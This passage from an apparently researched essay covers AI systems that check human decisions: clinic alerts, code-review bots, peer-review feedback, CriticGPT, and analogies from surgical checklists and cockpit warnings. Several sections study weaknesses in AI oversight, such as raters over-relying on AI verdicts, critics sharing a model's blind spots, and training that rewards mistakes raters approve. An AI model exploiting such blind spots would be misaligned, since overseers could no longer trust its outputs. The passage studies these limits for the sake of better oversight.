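Neither difference in patients' results was statistically clear. The two studies' figures for how often clinicians heeded the AI also can't be compared directly. The first study's 20% is the share of all visits that stayed red according to the AI, while the trial's 23.2% is the share of reviewed red alerts that clinicians didn't follow at all according to the panel. Even after coaching in the first study, the number of visits ending in red was still more than half the number starting in red, so many alerts remained unresolved there too.

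The length of visits is a hint that coaching mattered. In the first study, clinicians with the tool spent over three minutes longer on each patient, apparently because they were dealing with alerts. In the trial they took hardly any extra time, perhaps because they gave alerts less attention. But the studies may have measured time differently, and the engineers may have made the tool quicker to use.

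The trial's comparison group may also have been influenced by AI Consult. Enrolment began four days after the first study ended, in the same network and with almost the same number of clinicians. If the new random assignment was independent of the old one, about half of the comparison group had just spent 11 weeks with the tool. Any good habits they had kept would make it look less useful than it would in a comparison with clinicians who had never had it. Habits could also have spread between colleagues. One clinician in the first study noticed a "ripple effect on non users of AI".

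To test coaching fairly, researchers would give every clinic the same version of the tool, randomly choose which clinics receive coaching, and measure the same outcomes in all of them.

### From eleven weeks to several years

The first study shows that early neglect of alerts needn't be permanent. Clinicians left many alerts unresolved in the first month but heeded more later, the reverse of the usual pattern of alert fatigue.

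But the coached period lasted only seven weeks. People may respond to a new ranking or a visit from a coach, then lose interest once both become routine. The slipping among the least responsive clinicians might have been an early sign of this, or it might have been temporary.

Slow erosion would be almost invisible in studies this short. If the share of alerts that clinicians heed fell by 3% of its current value each month, it would still be at 91% of its original level after three months, and ordinary week-to-week variation could hide the drop. After two years it would be at 48%.

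The share of visits that started in red fell by ten percentage points in 11 weeks, but that is a poor guide to later gains, because clinicians probably learned the easiest lessons first. Over several years, many of the coached clinicians would also leave, and their replacements would need coaching.

These studies also can't show how clinicians would perform if they lost the tool after years of use. Obong'o and colleagues didn't examine dependence on AI, and they note that little research exists on what happens when clinics withdraw it. Some clinicians in the trial's comparison group may have recently lost access to AI Consult. If so, comparing their first decisions with those of colleagues who had never had it would be a small test of whether the lessons lasted at least a few months.

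Mateen told NPR in July 2026 that he was working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. In the trial, the language model cost about four cents per patient. Coaches, peer champions and longer visits would cost more, so a health system could easily adopt the software without them.

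## AI critics of code, peer reviews and ratings of AI answers

Google has run automatic checks on its programmers' work on a far larger scale than Penda ran AI Consult. By January 2018, its Tricorder system was examining about 50,000 proposed code changes a day. Most of these checks were simple rules rather than AI, but they also produced false alarms, which Google's engineers limited to a level that programmers would tolerate.

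### Google's limit on false alarms

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) describes three failed attempts to get programmers to use FindBugs, which looks for common mistakes in Java code. Google first listed the tool's warnings on a separate web page, which few people visited. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing the warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of the 3,954 warnings they reviewed but fixed only 16%, because many of the bugs were real but unimportant. Google then posted the warnings in code review, where a colleague reads each change before it joins the shared code. It stopped in 2011, partly because false alarms had made programmers lose confidence in the tool.

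Google's later limits apply to "effective false positives", which are warnings that programmers see but don't act on. A correct warning counts as one if nobody understands it, and a mistaken warning doesn't count if it prompts someone to tidy the code. The limits are stricter for more disruptive warnings. A check that stops a program from being built must have no effective false positives, while a check that warns during code review may have up to 10%.

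This limit is strict. The doctor in the earlier example errs in 2% of decisions. If an AI catches 90% of those errors and 90% of its flags must be right, it can raise false alarms on only about 0.2% of the doctor's right decisions. The first AI in that example raised them on 10%.

Programmers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each warning. In 2018 they clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times. If "Not useful" clicks exceed 10% for a check, Google switches it off until its authors improve it. This could remove correct but unpopular warnings, much as the manager switched off flags about certain drugs. But each "Not useful" click also sends a report to the check's authors. About once a week, a programmer complained that one check had miscounted, but the check was right every time. Its authors rewrote the message to explain the rule, and the complaints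 stopped.

Language models make this limit harder to meet. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judged correct code to be faulty, and that more elaborate instructions could make this worse. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, permanently stopped rewarding bug reports after AI-generated reports pushed the share of confirmed ones below 5%.

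Language models can also help remove false alarms raised by bug checkers. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), the best method for sorting real warnings from false ones in a company's code was right 93% to 94% of the time. However, a filter like this can't find bugs that the checker missed.

### How often programmers act on AI comments

Estimates of how often programmers act on an AI reviewer's comments vary widely. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found that programmers at one company acted on 73.8% of them. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examined AI review tools in 178 open-source projects and found that the code changed after only 20 of one tool's 773 comments (2.6%).

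*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) collected 54,713 AI comments from 341 open-source projects and counted how many discussions someone had marked as resolved.

| AI reviewer | Comments | Marked as resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |

A programmer can mark a discussion as resolved without changing any code, so these figures may overstate how often people took the advice. They also miss some cases where people accepted a comment but left the discussion unresolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which the code's author had replied, and in 114 of them the author had accepted the comment.

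In 112 of the other discussions, the programmer had written the code that way on purpose, often because of constraints that the AI couldn't see. In 67, the AI's suggestion was wrong. Programmers therefore had good reasons for many of their overrides. But only about 7% of all unresolved comments received a reply. For the rest, nobody knows whether the programmer considered the comment and rejected it or never read it.

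Comments that included a ready-made code change were the most likely to be resolved, and long, complex comments were less likely to be. This may mean that short, specific comments are better, or only that people accept changes they can apply with one click.

In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 45% of developers said they frequently saw AI comments that the code's author hadn't responded to. Many human reviewers now sort AI comments for the author, with 56% reporting that they dismiss or flag inaccurate ones and 51% that they endorse accurate ones. This can protect authors from false alarms, but it takes reviewers' time. At the company in the 2024 study, the average time to finish a review rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the AI was introduced, although it fell by almost half in one project.

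### Signs of fading attention

These rates are totals, so they don't show whether programmers acted on fewer comments as the months passed. The closest evidence comes from the reverse case, where people review AI-written code.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI-written code. Between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and effort on detailed comments fell by 22%. The AI's changes hadn't become smaller. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found a similar rise in approvals but no significant decline in how specific or useful the comments were.

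Reviewers may have become careless, or they may have learned which AI changes they could trust. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how many of the approved changes contained bugs.

A programmer who reviews a colleague's code with an AI's help could also become less careful. In the *Level Up!* survey, 46% of developers said they often worried that over-reliance on AI would make reviews shallower. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Humans continued to review about 80% of the changes that showed no signs of AI use, but the number of comments per thousand lines fell. AI reviewers may have taken over some of the commenting, but these figures can't show whether they did.

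### Comments on peer reviews

In late 2024 ICLR, a large AI conference, tested an AI that commented on peer reviews for its 2025 meeting. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The researchers randomly divided the submitted papers into three equal groups and selected none of the reviews for AI feedback in the first group, a random half in the second and all in the third. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the AI privately pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the advice.

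Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. They adopted about 18% of the suggestions, based on a language model's comparison of the versions. Reviewers who submitted close to the deadline revised less often, perhaps because they had no time or because early reviewers are more conscientious.

Thakkar and colleagues chose 100 revised reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Two AI researchers compared them with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. This is good evidence that following the advice improves a review, but not that reviews improved much overall. On average, being selected for feedback made a review only 14 words longer.

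The AI also did little to check whether reviewers had judged the papers correctly. It had no access to their scores. It rarely flagged a reviewer's misunderstanding of a paper, because its designers required it to quote the passage that proved the mistake. This requirement prevented false alarms but probably let many misunderstandings through. Papers whose reviews received AI feedback were accepted 32.3% of the time, compared with 30.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

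The experiment lasted four weeks and gave feedback on each review only once, so it is closer to a test of the immediate effect than of the effect after several conferences.

### CriticGPT and the people who rate AI answers

If a rater misses a mistake in an answer that a company uses for training, the model can learn to repeat it, so a single human error can affect many later answers.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into the code, so the researchers knew which bugs CriticGPT should find. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than programmers who reviewed the code, although the reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece.

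When reviewing mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, programmers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more thorough reviews than those who worked alone. They also reported more trivial complaints and bugs that didn't exist, though fewer than CriticGPT did without them. The programmers often deleted the AI's comments but less often added their own, so the AI did much of the searching and the programmers filtered what it found.

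Another OpenAI test was closer to an AI check on human decisions, because CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a person had already rated flawless. Whenever it found a problem, someone re-rated the answer with the critique beside it. In 24% of these cases, the critique led to a substantially lower rating. When a second rater judged "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave only 6% a similarly low rating.

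CriticGPT's flags were therefore informative, although about three-quarters of them didn't lead to a substantially lower rating. Some of the 24% that did may have come from raters who accepted a convincing but mistaken critique. McAleese and colleagues could make CriticGPT list more problems, but it then invented more false bugs as well as catching more real ones. They didn't know which balance between the two would produce the best-trained model.

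### Evidence or a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which kinds of help from an AI lead raters to rely on it too much (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). They asked people to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average person. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident.

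The researchers then gave different groups different parts of the AI's work on these difficult sentences. The table shows how often people were right. The 45% figure is an estimate from the other results.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

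Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict helped them most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with the AI's confidence also led to over-reliance. Showing evidence without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no clear harm when it was wrong. People who saw the AI argue for both answers didn't over-rely on it, but they gained nothing. Paying a bonus for accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance.

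These people saw the AI's work before they answered, so an AI that checks decisions after people make them might mislead them less. Still, the results suggest that a flag should show a doctor the evidence against a prescription rather than just mark it as wrong.

As people gained practice, the evidence no longer clearly helped them. In a later round with the same pool of raters, people without AI help judged 74.1% of the difficult sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. Seeing everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Some of the improvement could have come from changes in who took part, but the result suggests that help which suits beginners can harm the same people later, even if the AI stays the same.

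### Fewer corrections of the AI's mistakes

Two 2026 studies of a broader range of tasks suggest that AI help often fails where raters need it most. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points when the AI's suggestion was right but only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

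Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many about whether an AI had behaved deceptively or unsafely. For each question they took the most common answer among three people. In one form of help, each person saw up to three possible answers, with reasons, from the AI model Claude Sonnet.

| | Right without help | Right with help |
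|---|---|---|
| Questions Sonnet got right | 76.2% | 83.5% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people gave about 190 more right answers where Sonnet was right and about 220 fewer where it was wrong. This makes oversight worse, because people add nothing by agreeing with an AI that is already right. A different form of help from Gemini raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, yet people still corrected far fewer of Gemini's mistakes. People also recognised 89.7% of unsafe plans by AI agents without help, but only 84.9% with Gemini's help and 81.2% with Sonnet's.

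Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. They suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's, as an AI check does, but they didn't test this.

### When the critic shares the model's blind spots

An AI that checks a doctor was trained differently from the doctor and may notice different things, but an AI critic that helps someone judge another AI may have been trained on much the same text as that AI. If both have learned the same falsehood, the critic will not flag it, and the rater may take the lack of criticism as approval. This can happen even if the critic is not sycophantic.

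Using another company's model may not solve the problem. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly two judges' errors coincided, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means both err on the same questions. The figure was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini, which come from different companies, and 0.41 for people and models. A person's independent judgement therefore tends to add more information than a second model's, even when the person is no more accurate.

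Adding more critics may not help much either. *Refute-or-Promote* describes how more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to find fault, all agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a security flaw. A single practical test proved that the flaw didn't exist. Agreement among critics is weak evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes, whether those are false alarms, as here, or missed errors.

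CriticGPT and ChatGPT were especially similar, because OpenAI built both from the same partly trained model. OpenAI's main tests couldn't fully reveal the blind spots they shared. One set of code contained bugs that people had inserted, and the other contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, but only ones a person had already caught. So the tests couldn't measure how often a rater and CriticGPT would both miss one of ChatGPT's own mistakes.

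Training can make this problem worse over time. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in every 1,000 answers. The critic catches 90% of one kind of mistake and 10% of another, and raters catch nothing else. Training on their ratings removes most mistakes of the first kind but leaves the second kind untouched:

| | First kind | Second kind | Mistakes caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
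| After training | 10 | 50 | 14 | 23% |

The model now makes 40% fewer mistakes, but the critic catches less than a quarter of them, although neither the critic nor the raters have changed. Correct flags have fallen by 72%, so anyone who counts flags will think the model has improved more than it has. If training also rewards mistakes that raters approve, those mistakes could become more common while the number of flags stays low.

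Raters most need an AI critic when an answer is too long or difficult for them to judge alone, but on those answers they are also least likely to notice mistakes the critic missed. If the answer is code, running it can reveal some of these mistakes without relying on anyone's judgement. There may be no such test for a long argument or a plan whose results are years away.

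## What checklists, double checks and cockpit warnings show

Few AI checks have run for more than a couple of years, so their record can't show how a decade of daily use affects them. Hospitals and airlines have relied on checklists, second checkers and automatic warnings for much longer. Some of these safeguards kept working, and others became a formality or never achieved much.

### Surgical checklists

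In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item surgical checklist. The team goes through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items confirm facts, such as the patient's identity. Others make people talk to each other, for example by having everyone give their name and role.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). They compared 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted it with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%.

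Each of these hospitals had a local project leader, support from management, training and a visit from the researchers, and introduced the checklist in only one to four operating rooms. The study had no comparison group, and staff may have worked more carefully because they knew about it. It ran for less than a year, and Haynes and colleagues left open whether the benefit would last.

It is also unclear how the list helped. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. But at one hospital this share stayed at 94% and complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At another, the share fell from 67% to 64% and complications fell from 7.5% to 5.5%, though chance could explain a change in complications that small. The list may have improved teamwork, which the six steps didn't measure, or something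 else may have been making surgery safer.

From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals across the province to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted its checklist. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and both differences could be due to chance. The data are compatible with a fall of up to 20% in the odds of death, so the checklist may have saved some lives, but they are not compatible with a halving like the one in 2009.

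Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations once public reporting began. Most ran some kind of educational programme, but the province didn't require formal team training. The second period began only three months after each hospital adopted the checklist. The large benefit was missing from the start, so Ontario's result doesn't show a good safeguard losing its effect over time.

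A randomised trial in Norway was more encouraging. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), introduced the list to five surgical specialties at two hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% without the list to 11.5% in operations where staff completed all three parts. They fell nearly as much, by 7.5 percentage points, when the researchers counted every operation after the list was introduced, which suggests the benefit didn't come mainly from staff skipping the list for the sickest patients. The mix of operations changed during the trial, with many more orthopaedic ones at the end, but the researchers adjusted for this. Deaths didn't clearly fall. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, credits the success to the hospital's structured introduction of the list.

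The best evidence on whether the benefit lasts comes from Scotland, which introduced the checklist between 2008 and 2010. *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland* (2019), by Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, covers 6.8 million hospital admissions with an operation. The death rate was 0.76% in 2000 and barely changed through 2007. It fell quickly while hospitals were adopting the checklist and didn't rise again in the next four years. In 2014 it was 0.46%. The researchers found no such improvement among patients who had no operation.

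Scottish hospitals trained their staff and displayed charts of how often each operating theatre used the checklist. Teams from across the country met twice a year to share what worked. But the checklist was part of a national safety programme that also aimed to reduce infections and blood clots, so Ramsay and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from the checklist.

Other evidence is mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found that complications clearly fell in 10 of the 20 studies that measured them, and deaths in 4 of 18. None of those four studies was in a developed country. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, examined three analyses that pooled earlier studies. All three favoured the checklist, but most of the pooled studies were observational. González Mariño rated overall confidence in the three analyses'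 results as "critically low", using a standard tool for judging such analyses.

Checklists seem to work best where hospitals put effort into them. *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* contrasts Ontario's rapid introduction with a South Carolina programme that reported 22% fewer deaths. But the South Carolina programme was voluntary, and hospitals that complete such a programme are probably improving in other ways too. The effect of coaching at Penda's clinics in Nairobi is similarly hard to isolate, because the software and the clinicians' experience were improving at the same time.

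### Completed on paper

Ontario's hospitals reported the 98% figure themselves, and video suggests that such figures can be misleading. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared recordings of 45 operations in a Danish operating room with the patients' records. The records listed 89% of the checklist items as completed, but the recordings showed staff completing only 47%. The table shows some examples.

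| Item | Spoken at the right time, on video | Ticked in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, before the first cut | 100% | 100% |
| Surgeon's review of critical steps | 69% | 91% |
| Whether the patient needs antibiotics | 11% | 69% |
| Introducing the team | 7% | 96% |

The video figures understate how much staff checked, because an item qualified only if someone said it aloud at the right time. Staff counted the instruments and sponges in every operation, but often too early to qualify. They also tested equipment without announcing it. The missing conversations still matter, because when a nurse tests a monitor silently, nobody else learns the result.

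Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, interviewed 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists. Several said staff marked the list as complete when it wasn't. One surgeon said nurses were inclined to do this because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. Another said many people were "just going through the motions". Most of the invited clinicians didn't take part, so the interviews can't show how common the problem is.

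Hospitals could make the same mistake with an AI check by counting how many flags doctors acknowledge. If a manager questions every unacknowledged flag, doctors will learn to acknowledge them all, whether or not they have read them.

### Pilots who know the list by heart

Airlines have used checklists for much longer than surgeons have. Pilots usually set the controls from memory, then use the list to confirm the settings. One pilot reads out each item, and the other looks at the control and answers. The list can reveal anything they forgot, and each pilot can catch the other's mistakes.

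In *Cockpit Checklists* (1993), Degani and Wiener sat in on 72 flights with 42 crews and saw pilots bypass both the written card and the second pilot's check. On some night flights, a pilot took out the card but didn't switch on a light to read it. Others only touched the card before reciting the items from memory. Some gave the right answer immediately, without looking at the control, while the pilot reading the list kept their eyes on the card. To save time, some pilots read out several items together and their partners answered them all at once. Degani and Wiener didn't tell crews what they were studying, but they didn't count how often each shortcut occurred.

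Pilots learn to answer by rote partly because the answer is almost always the same. If a crew forgets to set the flaps once in 1,000 flights, the right answer to the question about flaps is "set" on the other 999. In the terms used for alarms, the question has a precision of 0.1%. People put up with it because it takes only a second or two.

A checklist has the same questions every time, whereas an AI check flags a decision only when its own assessment differs. People can't answer a flag by rote if they don't know what it will be about, and the AI can catch mistakes that no checklist covers. But when the AI raises no flag, it doesn't prompt anyone to look again, so a doctor may miss a mistake that a checklist could have helped them notice. Replacing a checklist with an AI check therefore removes some protection even if the AI is more accurate.

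Cockpit checklists remain useful after long use. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, recorded every deviation from standard procedure on 60 airline flights. Crews deviated from checklist procedure an average of 3.2 times per flight, often by answering an item without looking. But one airline's checklists had 197 items, each with several chances to deviate, so crews probably did so on well under 1% of those chances. Half the flights had two or fewer checklist deviations, but a few had many more, so some crews' habits were much worse than average.

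### Two people checking

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. The best evidence on whether this helps comes from a study published in 2021 by Johanna Westbrook and colleagues, who watched nurses give 5,140 doses at an Australian children's hospital. Hospital rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses double-checked more than nine in ten of these in some form, but made only 36 of the checks (1%) independently. In nearly all the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose they had worked out.

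For these doses, Westbrook and colleagues found no clear link between double-checking and fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it. Perhaps nurses who ask for a second opinion have a real doubt, while compulsory checks become routine. It could also be that more careful nurses ask for more checks.

A 2020 review by Alain Koyama and colleagues, including Westbrook, found too little evidence to say whether two nurses make fewer errors than one. Few of the studies were of good quality. Studies of poor double checks are also weak evidence about what good ones could achieve.

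In the cockpit, a second person often fails to catch a mistake or chooses not to mention it. Dismukes and Berman found that crews caught or discussed only 18% of deviations from procedure. Many were trivial, and pilots may have ignored them to keep a friendly atmosphere. Rank also mattered. Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations, while first officers, who are junior to captains, caught 12.1%.

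Unlike a junior colleague, an AI has no career to protect, so it could object to a senior surgeon as readily as to a trainee, provided that its training hasn't made it reluctant to disagree. But adding a second person to work alongside the AI may help little. In Skitka's flight-simulator experiments, two-person crews followed the automated aid's wrong instructions about as often as people working alone. Both crew members saw the same aid, so the same wrong instruction could mislead them both.

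### When two barriers fail together

Suppose a crew forgets to set the flaps on one takeoff in 10,000, and a warning horn fails to sound on one in 1,000. If the horn is no more likely to fail on flights where the crew forgets, engineers can multiply the two probabilities, and both failures will happen on only one takeoff in 10 million. But if a single electrical fault both distracts the crew and silences the horn, the true risk could be many times higher.

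The same problem limits what extra checkers can achieve. Suppose each checker misses 10% of errors. In the last column of the table, 2% of errors are impossible for anyone to see, perhaps because a crucial fact isn't in the record, and the checkers miss the rest independently.

| Checkers | Errors missed if fully independent | Errors missed if 2% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
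| Two | 1% | 2.7% |
| Three | 0.1% | 2.1% |

A third checker makes the system ten times safer in the first case but hardly helps in the second. Testing the checkers separately wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because the miss rate would be 10% in both.

Separate work doesn't guarantee independent failures. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program without consulting each other. They ran every version on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as there would have been if failures were independent. The students had tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. A second version can still help, but multiplying the failure rates greatly exaggerates the benefit.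 The errors of AI models from different companies also often coincide.

In a 2004 paper about guarding nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra safeguards can even make a system less safe, in three ways:

- A safeguard can cause a failure itself. In 1966 a piece of metal that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. Extra guards at a nuclear site similarly include extra people who might steal from it.
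- People can leave the work to each other. If two checkers rely on each other and each misses 35% of errors instead of 10%, together they miss about 12%, which is worse than one careful checker.
- People can take more risks because they feel protected. For example, managers might have doctors see more patients per hour once an AI is checking their prescriptions.

All three can happen with an AI check. A false alarm could persuade a doctor to withdraw the right drug, so the safeguard would cause the harm it was meant to prevent. The other two are forms of complacency, and the third can affect an organisation even if its doctors stay as careful as before.

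The obvious objection to Sagan comes from aviation. Airliners have spare engines, instruments, computers and pilots, and flying has become extremely safe. Dismukes and Berman judged the consequences of departures from procedure on about half of the flights they observed, and 89% of those departures only slightly weakened a safeguard. They conclude that the system of overlapping safeguards "works fairly well".

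However, airlines also work to keep their spares from failing together. In 1983 an Eastern Air Lines jet lost oil from all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each of them. The crew shut down one engine, the other two then failed, and they restarted the first just in time to land in Miami. For twin-engined planes on long routes over water, airlines now avoid having one mechanic do the same job on both engines during a single visit. Aviation's record is good evidence for redundancy that people actively keep independent, but much weaker evidence for adding another check without that effort.

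Airlines have also had to decide whether an automatic warning should replace a human check. Degani and Wiener describe Boeing's policy for its 757, which left items off the normal checklist if the plane's computer already monitored them. This shortens the list, so pilots may perform it more carefully. But if the computer fails, the crew has no checklist to fall back on for those items.

*Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) lists three crashes, in 1987, 1988 and 2008, in which the crew hadn't set the flaps for takeoff and the automatic warning also failed. These crashes show that a crew can't treat the absence of a warning as proof that the plane is ready. They don't prove that the crew's error and the warning's failure were connected, because if the warning had worked, there would probably have been no crash to investigate.

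### Warnings about the ground

In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain ridge on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, and US regulators soon required airlines to install ground-proximity warnings. The early systems measured the height above the ground directly below and how fast it was shrinking. They couldn't detect a mountain ahead, so a warning near steep terrain could come too late. They also went off during safe approaches over rising ground, and the frequent false alarms made pilots distrust them.

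In 1983 the ground proximity warning sounded as an Avianca Boeing 747 descended towards Madrid. The captain replied "bueno, bueno" ("all right, all right") but didn't climb, and 181 people died. He evidently heard the warning, but nobody can know whether earlier false alarms had led him to discount it. An American Airlines crew near Cali, Colombia, reacted quickly to the warning in 1995, but their plane hit a mountain less than 15 seconds after it began.

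Engineers reduced false alarms by refining the rules, for example to account for whether the plane was ready to land. The biggest improvement came in the 1990s, when new systems began comparing the plane's position with a stored map of the terrain. These systems can warn a crew earlier, up to about a minute before a collision, and with fewer false alarms, because they have better information, which no change of threshold could have supplied.

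Crashes of this kind have since become much rarer, although satellite navigation and safer approach procedures also helped. But pilots can still override a good warning. In 2012, on a demonstration flight in Indonesia, the captain of a Sukhoi Superjet switched off the terrain warning, apparently because he thought the map was wrong. The plane hit Mount Salak, killing all 45 people on board. Indonesian investigators concluded that the crew could have avoided the mountain by responding promptly.

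A warning's meaning also has to be obvious. On the Boeing 737, the same horn warned of a wrong setting for takeoff and of low cabin pressure. Pilots heard it during tests before every flight, so the takeoff meaning was far more familiar. In 2005 a Helios Airways 737 climbed out of Larnaca, Cyprus, without proper cabin pressure, and both pilots lost consciousness. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation suggests that pilots in this position are likely to forget that the horn can also signal low pressure. People who heed an unclear warning can still solve the wrong problem, as a doctor could after a brief AI flag such as "check dose".

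### Commands to climb or descend

Collision-avoidance systems give pilots instructions as well as warnings. They exchange signals with nearby aircraft, and if two are on course to collide, they tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. This works well only if neither crew does the opposite of what it is told.

James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported in 2007 that only about 13% of pilots' responses in radar recordings from the Boston area were as prompt and strong as the system assumed, and that some pilots moved in the wrong direction. Some may have seen the other plane and decided that the command was unnecessary. A weak response can still be enough to avoid a collision, so the system didn't necessarily fail in the other 87% of cases.

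On 1 July 2002, two planes approached each other at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller told the crew of a Russian passenger jet to descend. Moments later, the jet's collision-avoidance system told them to climb. The Russian crew followed the controller, while the crew of the other plane, a cargo jet, followed their own system's command to descend. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board both.

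Before the collision, official guidance was inconsistent about whether pilots should follow the system or the controller. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, clarified that pilots must follow the system's command even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the plane.

Doctors should not obey AI flags the way pilots obey cockpit warnings. Pilots may have only seconds to act, the warning system has measurements they lack, and an unnecessary climb usually does little harm. Doctors have more time and often know things about the patient that the AI doesn't. In the earlier prescription example, obeying every flag from the first AI would do far more harm than good.

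Airline pilots also practise these emergencies regularly in simulators, so they have rehearsed how to respond to a real warning. Few users of an AI check get comparable training. They may also see many more flags than pilots see terrain warnings, which makes them more likely to tire of the flags.

In the table, a false alarm from a checklist or a second nurse means checking something that was already right.

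| Safeguard | Independence from the person | How often it intervenes | Prescribed response | Training | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Low, because the same people answer | Every time | Look and confirm | Varies widely | Seconds |
| Second nurse | Usually low in practice | Every dose that requires it | Recheck and agree | Part of ordinary nursing | A nurse's time |
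| Terrain warning | High, with its own measurements | Rarely | Pull up at once | Regular simulator practice | Sometimes an abandoned landing |
| Collision-avoidance command | High, with its own measurements | Rarely | Follow it, even against the controller | Regular simulator practice | Usually a small change of height |
| AI check | Higher if it judges the case without seeing the person's decision | From under 1% of women in German breast screening to nearly half of visits at Penda | Usually none, since the person decides | Often brief | From a second look to the loss of a drug the patient needs |

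## Ways to keep the check working

Airliners sound their most urgent alarms only for dangers that need a response within seconds and show lesser problems as quieter messages. Grading an AI's flags the same way mainly reduces alert fatigue. In 1988 the psychologist Robert Sorkin and his colleagues proposed "likelihood alarms", which indicate how probable a problem is instead of only sounding or staying silent. Penda's red, yellow and green responses are graded by how serious the problem is instead.

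Suppose the AI from the original prescription example interrupts the doctor only when a prescription's score passes the strict threshold, which has a 1% false-alarm rate. Prescriptions that pass only the old threshold get a mark that the doctor can open or ignore.

| | Number per year | True flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
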